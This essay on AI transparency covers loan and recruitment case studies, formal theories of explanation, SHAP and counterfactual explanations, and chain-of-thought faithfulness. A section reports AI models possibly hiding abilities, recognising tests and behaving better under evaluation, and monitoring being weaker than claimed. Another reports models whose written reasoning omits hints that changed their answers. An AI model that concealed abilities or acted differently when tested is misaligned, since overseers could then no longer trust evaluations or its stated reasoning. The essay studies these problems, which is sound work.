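The refused applicant would gain little from a complete account of the bank's network. Even if she could read through a billion features, she wouldn't learn from them that a clerk had mistyped her income, or who had set the cutoff for refusals.

An adviser could read the account for her and explain the part that matters to her in plain words. This is a good reason for experts to want better tools, and such an account could also reveal faults that reruns of the model would miss. But she needs only the adviser's answer, and for planning her next application she can already get one without any account of the weights. Amodei points out that companies can't use opaque models for some mortgage decisions because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. That shows a need for explanations of individual decisions, which require much less than an account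 of the whole network.

Developers who want to repair a known fault don't usually need a complete account either. If they suspect that the cancer network uses marks in the images, they can remove the marks and see whether its predictions change. Interpretability tools could help by suggesting which marks to try. Ratti treats scientists' control over their methods as a matter of degree. He asks whether the methods respond to the standards of the field and whether someone can trace how a result came about. Scientists can improve on both without understanding every weight.

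Scientists who hope to learn something new from a network need to understand more of it than those who only want its predictions. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a model trained on simulated orbits that could predict the movements of planets but had not learned the laws behind them. An astronomer could use it to predict where a planet will be next month. To find a new law in the model, the astronomer would have to know what rule it learned, though not every detail of how the weights implement it.

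The claim that full understanding is unnecessary holds for many common purposes. It is weakest for an examiner who has to rule out a harm. She can find a fault by understanding only the part of the network that contains it, but to show that there is no such fault, she also needs some assurance about the parts she has not understood.

### Ruling out a harm

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* tries to show that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that their developer did not intend. The argument doesn't depend on understanding the models completely. The report gives four reasons to think that severe, hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic designed training to produce misalignment, a review of how the current models were trained, and an assessment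 of their behaviour. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

Anthropic also listed ways this argument could fail. Its models might have abilities that they hide, or they might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Some forms of misalignment might appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected.

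METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

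They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

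METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March about a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

An invented example shows why a test's sensitivity matters. Suppose one in ten models is dangerously misaligned, and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If most of the dangerous models detect the test and it catches only 30 per cent, that chance is about 7 per cent. The model passes in both cases, so an examiner can't tell which situation she is in without knowing how sensitive the test is.

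Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at those benchmarks.

More access would help with some of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR was assessing how much the models speed up research, which an examiner can study through the models' work. Misalignment that appears only when a model believes nobody is testing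 it is harder to find in such data.

Something like Amodei's brain scan would be most valuable here, because it could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour during a test. But the scan would also have to be sensitive. If researchers have found only 3 per cent of a model's features, the absence of deception among those features is weak evidence about the rest. An examiner can do without full understanding in the strict sense, since she doesn't need to know how the model plans rhymes or remembers capitals. But she needs good reason to believe that the search has covered every part of the network that could produce the harm, and with current methods she can't be sure in advance which parts those are.

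## How do a stakeholder's questions fix what must be visible?

An examiner who has to rule out unforeseen harms may need to look at almost every part of a network. Most people who deal with an AI system have narrower questions. Once someone spells out their question, it is easier to tell which parts of the system they need to see.

### What a why-question leaves unsaid

In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) sets out an influential pragmatic theory of explanation for science in general. He argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the wording of the question rarely settles what the person wants to know. Suppose someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. They may want to know why this conductor warped and another one didn't, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. They may also be asking about the events that led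 to the warping, the conditions that made it possible, such as a magnetic field, or the function the bend serves in the station.

He therefore treats a why-question as a combination of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a reason of the kind R specifies. The answer is true if P and A are true and the other members of X are false.

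In the bank's toy network, the answer to an applicant's question depends on the contrast she draws. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is 50 per cent or less, so it accepts the first applicant, at 35 per cent, and refuses the second, at 73 per cent. If she asks why the bank refused her instead of accepting her, her home address is a possible answer, because with a district score of 0.25 instead of 0.4 her estimated risk would have been 50 per cent. If she asks why the bank refused her but accepted him, her address doesn't answer the question, because both applicants had a score of 0.4. The bank would have to cite income or age, where they differ.

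The relevance relation also affects what counts as an answer. If she wants to know what led up to the refusal, the answer may be that a clerk mistyped her income. If she wants the bank's reason for setting the limit at 50 per cent, she will not find it in the network.

She will probably just ask the bank "why?" in her letter. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) report in *Explainable AI* that most researchers who study explanation think all why-questions involve a contrast, but warn that it may be hard to find out from the person asking which contrast she means. If the bank sends everyone the same explanation, it in effect chooses the contrast for her.

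Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. In one of his examples, each department of a university admits women and men at about the same rate, but the university admits a smaller share of women overall because women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. If we ask why the university rejected Janet, "she applied to the history department" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because once we know the department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances.

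A bank could defend its network in the same way, by showing that once we know an applicant's district, her ethnicity makes no further difference to the estimate. This may be a good answer to a question about one applicant, but it does not answer a regulator who wants to know whether the district score is a proxy for ethnicity.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. If anything can count as relevant, one could explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* considers the reply, on van Fraassen's behalf, that current science rules out such relations. But then the theory offers little help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. *Explanation from Specification*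 (2020), which applies the theory to machine learning, adds that a computer must be able to carry out any approach used in AI. Somebody therefore has to write down the relevance relation, and that person has considerable power over what the applicant is told.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways that a person's interests can affect an explanation. Interests clearly influence which question the person asks. A much stronger claim is that they also influence whether a given fact answers that question once it is fully specified. Van Fraassen seems to make the stronger claim, but a transparency requirement that varies with the audience needs only the weaker one. For example, the applicant can choose to compare herself with the first applicant, but neither she nor the bank can choose whether the two applicants had the same district score.

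### Four questions about the same network

Zednik uses questions to work out what each role in the bank needs to know. He takes them from David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that scientists should explain vision and other mental abilities at three levels. Marr also applied the levels to a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers *what* the register does and *why*. The register turns a list of prices into a total because customers in the shop owe the sum of the prices. The algorithmic level covers *how* it does this, through steps such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementational level covers *where* it does this, in wheels or chips.

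A what-question about a network asks which function f maps its input values to its output values. A why-question asks which regularity f′ links the things in the world that those values represent, and whether f matches f′.

| Question | What the answer has to cite | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Input values, output values and the function between them | An application with these entries gets a risk of 0.794 |
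| Why does it do that? | Features of the world and the regularity between them | Earlier borrowers with low incomes defaulted more often |
| How does it do that? | Intermediate states and the steps between them | The network sorts applicants into categories it has learned |
| Where does it do that? | Physical components | The chip or data centre that does the calculation |

A teller who enters applications mostly has what-questions. She has to know, for instance, that the program expects the year of birth first, because the estimate will be meaningless if she types the day first. A heatmap, which shows how much each input contributed to an output, can help her find such mistakes. When an estimate is suspiciously high, an error in an influential input like the date of birth is a more likely cause than a misspelt surname.

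The regulator's why-question is whether the network has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, so the answer has to be about borrowers and their birthplaces rather than the names of variables in the program. Zednik describes this as "looking out" at the environment instead of "looking inside" the system. He illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The friendly tanks appeared in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and someone who asked only what the network did would not have discovered that it had learned to recognise the weather.

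Zednik assigns examiners mostly why-questions in his main discussion, but he adds how-questions in his conclusion. The addition seems right. A regulator can confirm a suspicion about birthplaces by comparing inputs and outputs, but if she has no suspicion yet, she may have to look inside the system to form one.

A developer who wants to change the network's behaviour needs to know how it works, but the weights themselves seldom help. Zednik imagines that the bank's network has learned categories that roughly match traits like "honest" or "foolhardy", and that it classes someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. A developer who found this category could test what it contributes to the estimate and alter it.

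He also describes a real experiment, by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), on networks that read nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before using its result, or keep a running total and flip signs as needed. Just after reading the 3, it should represent −1 under the first strategy and 6 under the second. The researchers trained another network to extract this number from the first network's internal values, and the extracted numbers fitted the running total better. They could then answer the how-question by describing a running total, without referring to any individual weight.

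Where-questions also mostly come from developers, especially those who choose or repair hardware. But investigators of a fatal self-driving car crash may need to recover data from a particular component of the car. A loan applicant may want to know which country her data is in, because that affects which laws protect it, and examiners who enforce limits on sending data abroad may need to know this too.

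Zednik thinks applicants are entitled to answers about why but not about what or how. He argues that a person's data belongs to her, while the structures and processes that represent it belong to the company. This seems too narrow for the applicant whose income the clerk mistyped. A true answer to her why-question would be that people with low incomes default more often, but the income entry that would reveal the mistake is part of an answer to a what-question. Zednik accepts, however, that people may learn which personal information a system holds about them. If that includes the recorded values, the line between what and why is less sharp than his assignment of roles suggests.

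The labels can also mislead, because other writers use the same words for different questions. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) counts "what if?" as a how-question, since it asks what would happen if someone intervened. The applicant who asks what the bank would have decided if her income were higher is asking a how-question for Miller, but a what-question for Zednik, since the function f already contains the answer. A rule that requires the bank to explain "how" it reached a decision could mean either, so the rule should state the questions in full.

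### Whether the system contains an answer

Van Fraassen's theory helps people choose among true answers. Brännström and colleagues first ask whether a system contains an answer at all. By "system" they mean the software together with the people and records around it, and they represent all of these in one diagram called an information network.

An information network consists of sites and channels. A site is a place where information sits, such as a CV or a score. A channel is a step that turns the information at some sites into information at others, such as a meeting that turns scores into a shortlist. The sites are ordered so that each channel's inputs come before its outputs, which means information never flows in a circle. In symbols, a network is N = ⟨S, C, ≥⟩, where S is the set of sites, C the set of channels and ≥ the order.

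Refining a network means adding detail to it. "Application → decision" is a very rough network for the bank, and "application → estimate → decision" refines it. L(N) is the set of all networks that agree with N and are at least as detailed. Adding detail to N shrinks L(N), because each new detail rules out some of these networks.

A question then amounts to a list of alternatives. "Does the estimate depend on the home address?" has two. One contains every network with a path from the address to the estimate, and the other contains every network without such a path. The system settles the question if what we know about its structure leaves only one alternative open. Brännström and colleagues give three conditions:

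- **Conformance.** The system has to fit what the question takes for granted. If the bank makes no estimates, nobody can say whether they depend on the address.
- **Partial settling.** The system rules out at least one alternative.
- **Full settling.** The system fits exactly one alternative.

To put this in symbols, let P be the set of networks that fit everything known about the system, and let L(N₁), …, L(Nₖ) be the alternatives of a question Q. Combining all the alternatives gives !Q, which represents what the question takes for granted. The overlap that all the alternatives share is meet(Q). For a yes-or-no question it is empty. The conditions, slightly simplified, are:

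| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Conformance | P ⊆ !Q |
| Partial settling | P ⊂ !Q and P ⊈ meet(Q) |
| Full settling | P ⊆ L(Nᵢ) for exactly one i |

The formula for partial settling is looser than the description in words. Suppose all we learn about the bank is that two clerks share the data entry. This makes P smaller than !Q, so the formula counts the question about the home address as partly settled, although both alternatives are still open. A safer formula would require P to rule out at least one alternative, so that P ∩ L(Nⱼ) = ∅ for some j. The proof in the paper treats this condition as a consequence of the original formula, but it isn't one.

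The conditions so far concern what the system contains, but a particular person may not be able to see all of it. Brännström and colleagues therefore describe a role R as ⟨Q_R, S_R, V_R⟩. Q_R is the set of questions that people in the role legitimately need answered, S_R is what they know about the system's design, and V_R is what they can see of actual cases. A system is transparent to the role if S_R settles every question in Q_R about the design and V_R settles every one about actual cases.

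If a score might have come about through steps that someone can't see, the steps she can see aren't enough to justify a claim about how it came about.

### A municipality considers a recruitment tool

Brännström and colleagues applied their account to a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. Under the EU AI Act, the company selling the tool is its provider and the municipality would be its deployer. The researchers interviewed staff on both sides for more than ten hours in total, read their documents, and drew information networks that the interviewees checked.

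For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored the CVs on a four-grade scale and then agreed on a shortlist in a meeting. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice. Nobody formally recorded the reasons for the shortlist.

The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer separately and produces a ranking. Its design shows that a CV does not affect the score, because no path connects the two. The design only partly settles whether scoring is automatic, since there are three automatic methods but human scorers assess a minority of candidates. It does not show how the model that scores free text works.

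The municipality could use the tool just to take in applications and filter out people who lack a mandatory qualification. It could also let the tool's ranking replace the first human scores but keep the shortlist meeting, or drop the meeting too and interview only the candidates at the top of the ranking. The researchers rated how well each arrangement would answer a list of questions. Some of their ratings for the existing process and for the version that keeps the meeting were:

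| Question | Existing process | Tool replaces the first scores |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: what would have changed my result? | Answerable from the design, partly from logs | Answerable from the design, not from logs |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Answerable | Partly answerable |
| Appeals assessor: did staff follow the procedure? | Not answerable from logs | Partly answerable from logs |

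Under either arrangement, the candidate needs someone with more access to answer her question. If the tool does the first scoring, that person could answer it by giving the scoring model a different reply and seeing what score it gets. A log is not enough, because it contains her replies and their scores but not the score another reply would have received. Brännström and colleagues also found that there were no good tools for such reruns.

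Even rerunning the model would produce only a new score. Whether that score would have put her on the shortlist depends on the meeting, so a full answer needs both the provider's model and the municipality's knowledge of how its staff use the scores, and neither organisation has both.

This boundary hides something more specific from the appeals assessor, who reviews contested decisions. Brännström and colleagues imagine a candidate who gives hostile replies to questions 3 and 4 and scores zero on both. Her replies to questions 5 to 20 are very competent but also score low. The assessor can see all the replies and scores, and can tell that the later scores are odd.

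The assessor can't see whether a person or the software did the scoring. Human scorers take earlier replies into account, whereas the software scores each reply independently, so the hostile replies could have affected the later scores only if a person did the scoring. If the software did it, the model may have a fault. The provider's documents describe when the tool passes a candidate to a human scorer, but the results sent to the municipality don't show when this has happened. Better notes at the municipality would not help, because its staff never receive this information.

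The candidate is in an even worse position. A chat interview feels like a conversation with one interviewer who judges the replies as they come. She has little reason to suspect that separate programs, or a person she never met, scored her replies afterwards, so she may not think to ask.

The tool makes at least one question easier to answer. The existing process left too few records to show whether staff had followed the procedure, but an assessor could check part of this from the tool's scores. Dropping the meeting, though, would make some questions inapplicable. A hiring manager would normally have to justify choosing one candidate over the others, but she can't do this for low-ranked candidates whom the software excluded before she saw them, so in the formal terms the question fails the test of conformance.

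After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human scorers had assessed. This disclosure alone would help the candidate, the appeals assessor and the human resources manager, since all three had questions that depended on that information.

The case is good evidence that the method can locate a gap precisely enough for someone to close it. It is weaker evidence that the formal apparatus is necessary, because an ordinary audit might well have found both problems. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments about arrangements that did not yet exist, and no real appeal has tested them. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the municipality's assessment as paid work, though the firm was not paid for the academic research.

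### Who decides which questions are legitimate

For Brännström and colleagues, a question is legitimate if someone needs the answer to exercise a right, fulfil a duty or meet a practical responsibility that comes with their role. A recruiter has to treat candidates equally, so she needs to be able to find out whether the recruitment process treats them equally. Their account depends less on individual interests than van Fraassen's does, because a question remains legitimate even if the person isn't curious about it or already knows the answer.

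Somebody still has to draw up the list of questions, and the researchers are clear that their method doesn't do this. In the case study, they used their interviewees' professional responsibilities as a substitute for untangling all the relevant law. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives, but report no interviews with candidates. Their list of candidates' questions, which they call illustrative, covers which criteria applied and how they affected the outcome, but not why the municipality chose those criteria.

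*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) argues that explanations of AI should also identify the ethical and social judgments behind a system's conclusions, so that stakeholders can challenge its assumptions. On this view, a rejected candidate may ask why a personality test should count toward an office job, even if the provider and the municipality can explain every score.

The definition of transparency covers only the questions on the list, so if the list for some role is empty, every system is transparent to that role, however secret it is. An organisation that writes its own list can therefore make its system count as more transparent by deleting the hard questions. Laws can prevent some of this by giving people rights that imply certain questions. But Brännström and colleagues report that many organisations struggle to say what their transparency obligations are once AI is involved, so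 even an organisation acting in good faith may leave questions out.

Deriving questions from duties helps with faults that nobody suspects. A duty to treat candidates equally justifies asking whether the scores disadvantage any group, even if no candidate has complained. But a very general duty, such as ensuring that a system causes no serious harm, leads to a question so broad that answering it might require knowing about nearly the whole network.

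### When the person cannot follow the answer

Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the person who gets an answer can understand it, for two reasons. First, an explanation is useless, however well presented, unless the system contains a true answer for it to convey. Second, the questions come from the person's own rights and responsibilities, so the answers should already be fairly meaningful to her.

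*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) defends a pragmatic theory on the grounds that there is no point in giving people explanations they can't understand, but it also warns against judging explanations by their effect on the audience. If the aim were only to get more cancer doctors to trust a system's diagnoses, hypnotising them would work just as well. Checking first that a true answer exists protects against this.

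The second reason is weaker. The question "What would have changed my result?" is narrow and follows directly from the candidate's right to contest the decision, but the answer could involve twenty separate scores and their weights. The researchers concede that their account doesn't guarantee understanding, and they call this the most important direction for further work. Hayes and colleagues proposed a definition of transparency that requires information to be understandable to its audience, so under that definition a system that merely contains the answer is not yet transparent to the candidate. Researchers can separately test whether she has understood an explanation.

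Sometimes it may be enough for someone else to understand the answer on the rejected candidate's behalf. Zednik suggests that when only specialists can follow an explanation, a society may have to protect people's rights through arrangements such as expert witnesses in court. This would work for the candidate only if she could find an expert and the provider let that expert see which scores came from a person and which from the software.

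## How can one test that an explanation is true and understood?

Even when a system contains the answer to an applicant's question, somebody has to put it into words. The bank could give her a false explanation, or a true one that she misreads. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, whether or not it convinces anyone. One can therefore test whether it is faithful by comparing it with the model, and whether she understood it by finding out what she can do with it.

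### Two ways of explaining a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that the model would have decided differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000 and reapply. The method looks for the smallest change v to her application x that makes the decision c(x + v) differ from c(x). In practice, programs often return a change that alters the decision without proving that it is the smallest.

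SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the model's output among the inputs. For a person x described by d inputs,

f(x) = average output + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

where Φⱼ(x) is the SHAP value of input j. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease, and the age of a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22. The patient's age thus accounts for a reduction of 0.22 in the score, relative to the average.

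A program can calculate these values by starting with another person's data, replacing the inputs one at a time with the patient's, and recording how much the output changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on the order of replacement, so the program averages each input's changes over all possible orders and over many other people.

The bank's toy network shows what this averaging can hide. Suppose we compare the second applicant only with the first. They have the same district score, so only income and age differ. The totals below are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

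| Income | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (first applicant's) | 0.3 (first applicant's) | −0.6 |
| 0.2 (second applicant's) | 0.3 (first applicant's) | 1.4 |
| 0.6 (first applicant's) | 0.5 (second applicant's) | −0.2 |
| 0.2 (second applicant's) | 0.5 (second applicant's) | 1.0 |

If we replace income first, it adds 2.0, and age then subtracts 0.4. If we replace age first, it adds 0.4, and income then adds 1.2. On average, income contributes 1.6 and age contributes 0. The district score also gets 0, because it never changes.

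These values are correct and add up to the difference between the two applicants' totals. But anyone who takes 0 to mean "makes no difference" would be wrong about both inputs. A higher age would have lowered the second applicant's risk, and a district score of 0.25 would have got her the loan. In a comparison with thousands of people, the effects would rarely cancel out exactly, but each value would still be an average that can hide opposite effects.

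### What people read into an explanation

The applicant with $4,000 will probably make a plan, such as finding a job that pays $55,000, saving $5,000 a year and reapplying at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that this plan relies on things the bank never told her. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would work too, which they call monotonicity. She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, which they call stability of the counterfactual. She may even think that the bank gives similar advice to people like her.

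All of this can be false even if the explanation is true. One model in the paper, a random forest, predicts people's incomes from US census data by combining the results of many decision trees. For one person, working more hours than recommended in the explanation made the prediction unfavourable again.

In the toy network, we can calculate exactly how far such advice holds. The second applicant would have got the loan with an income of 0.45, and would still get it if her income or age were higher, as long as her district score stayed at 0.4 or below. If she moved to a district with a score of 0.45, the network would estimate her risk at 58 per cent at the recommended income, and the bank would refuse her again.

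A doctor can similarly misread SHAP values. She may assume that similar patients have similar SHAP values for age. If a 53-year-old has a value of 0, the doctor may conclude that a 43-year-old patient would be at higher risk in ten years, or that the predicted risk always rises with age.

In one of the heart disease models that Günther and colleagues trained, most patients aged about 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, some patients of almost the same age had positive values and others had negative ones.

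Extrapolating from SHAP values can fail even when they follow a clear pattern. In one example, older patients with data similar to one patient's had higher SHAP values for age, yet that patient's score fell when the researchers raised age alone. This can happen because the score is the sum of all the SHAP values, and changing age may also change the value for another input, such as chest pain during exercise. A plot of the SHAP values for age doesn't show those other changes. The doctor can rely on the plot only if the model is at least approximately additive for patients like hers, meaning that it adds up separate contributions that each depend on a single input.

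### When an explanation narrows anything down

A faithful explanation can also be useless, for example if an applicant asks why her estimated risk is 73 per cent and the bank replies that the model's output was 73 per cent. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down how the model behaves in other cases.

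Their definition starts with the set of all models that the user considers possible. Once she knows the output for her own case, she can discard every model that would have given a different one. Call the remaining set F_predict. Once she has the explanation, she can also discard the models to which it would not apply, which leaves F_explain. Now take a random sample S of other cases and list the combinations of outputs that each set of models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if

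Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that was still possible before.

How much a user can learn from an explanation depends heavily on what she already knows about the model. Suppose the explanation is the model's slope at one point, meaning how fast the output changes with each input. If she knows that the model is linear, the slope and one output determine the whole model. If, for all she knows, the model has tiny wiggles, the slope might belong to one of them, so it rules out nothing about the outputs elsewhere.

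Something similar happens with SHAP values for decision trees. A tree with unlimited levels can single out each person in the sample and give them any output while leaving the patient's SHAP values unchanged, so the values are uninformative. A tree with at most three levels can't do this because it has at most eight different outputs, and the SHAP values become informative.

Counterfactual explanations that only give a change that would flip the decision are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. If the bank can guarantee that the change is the smallest possible, the applicant learns that the model would refuse every application closer to hers than the changed one.

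These theorems don't show that people's conclusions are usually false. The bank's model may well behave sensibly, in which case the applicant's savings plan would succeed, but she can't tell from the explanation whether it does. The definition also counts an explanation as informative even if it rules out behaviour only in a tiny region. The bank's advice could therefore count as informative and still stop applying when she turns a year older.

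### What an explanation card has to state

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card, on which the provider states how far an explanation holds. For example, one card advises a refused applicant in Germany to open a savings account with 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount would also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The same advice applies to applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

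Another card is for someone whose income a model predicts to be low. The prediction would improve with a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week instead of 25, but only if the person's education doesn't go beyond a master's. Few people would guess from the advice alone that a doctorate could undo the improvement.

The researchers used decision trees for these two cards, so they could read the limits from the trees' rules. A bank with a large neural network would have to find the limits another way, and it could miss exceptions if it tested only a sample of applications.

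The card for the doctor plots the SHAP values of the 50 patients most similar to hers. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in the score when the researchers vary the age of any of these patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to predict what a change in age would do.

Günther and colleagues also prove how well an additive model can approximate the original one within such a group. For each input j, they look at patients who share the same value of that input and measure how much its SHAP values still vary among them. If this leftover variance is on average at most ε for each of the d inputs,

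E[Var(Φⱼ(X) | Xⱼ)] ≤ ε

then there is an additive model g that approximates the original model f with a mean squared error of at most d²ε:

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ d²ε

Suppose the heart disease model has ten inputs, and each input's SHAP values typically vary by 0.02 among patients with the same value for that input. Then ε is 0.02² = 0.0004, and d²ε is 100 × 0.0004 = 0.04, so the typical error is at most the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. That is almost as large as the patient's SHAP value of −0.22, so the guarantee is too weak to support a conclusion about age. If the SHAP values varied by only 0.002, the typical error would be at most 0.02.

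The bound grows with d² because the errors for all ten inputs might point in the same direction. If they were uncorrelated, the mean squared error would be at most dε, or 0.004, and the typical error at most about 0.06. Both figures are averages over the group, so the error for a particular patient could be larger.

The cards address misreadings that the researchers expect people to make. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether people make them and whether the cards help.

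### Does a language model's written reasoning describe what it did?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, looks like an explanation, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, for instance, the hint is that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

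*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in these runs ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

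These percentages depend heavily on how the test is done. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

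*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for an answer, and those arguments might then determine its answer. A model can also mention a hint that did not influence it. Both points seem right, so these rates are better evidence that reasoning is incomplete than that it is false.

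A more direct test is to change the factors a model gives as decisive in its reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes this method. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of low income, one can raise the income and see whether it still refuses. Other researchers remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that tests on the text and tests on the model's knowledge give related but asymmetric results, so one can't simply replace the other.

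Even if every sentence in the reasoning is true, readers may not be able to tell which sentences mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave:

importance = chance just after the step − chance just before it

To estimate these chances, they cut off the reasoning at each step and had the model continue from there 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, this didn't change its chance of reaching the final answer. The second time, it found an error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. When other language models tried to pick out the important steps from the text, they did better than a simple baseline, but much worse than the best score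 possible given the noise in the measurements.

Du and colleagues also found that the reasoning often came after the outcome was largely settled. In 61 per cent of a small model's responses with extended reasoning switched on, its chance of reaching the correct answer was above half at the first step and stayed above half at every later step. Their models had at most 8 billion weights, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models.

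Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still help people notice dangerous behaviour, even if it is an incomplete record. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know whether the stated reason is the one that led to it, and a fluent text doesn't show that.

### Understanding as a skill

Even if the explanation is true, the applicant may not have understood it, and asking her is not enough to find out. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who receive an explanation overestimate how well they understand the model.

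Some philosophers therefore tie understanding to what people can do, though they disagree about how. Bengson holds that someone has practical understanding when she intellectually grasps a method, including how each step leads to the next, and that skilful action shows this grasp. Others identify understanding with having the right abilities. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that it requires skills, meaning abilities that people learn for particular tasks and can deliberately control. For example, finding a tumour in an X-ray takes training as well as good eyesight.

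Stuart suggests comparing skills by how often and how well people succeed, and by whether they still succeed when circumstances change. This is useful for testing whether someone understands an explanation, because merely repeating it isn't enough. An applicant who can recite "raise your balance to $14,000" may still not know what would happen if she also changed jobs. Stuart also thinks understanding in science should be a praiseworthy achievement. That condition doesn't suit a letter from a bank, which ought to be easy to understand.

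The applicant must be able to predict how the bank would decide a different case, notice mistakes such as a wrong income, and choose what to do next. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two tests of it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

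People can often guess an output without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore collects one prediction before the explanation and another after it. If people are right 70 per cent of the time before and 72 per cent after, the explanation has added only two percentage points, although 72 per cent might look impressive by itself.

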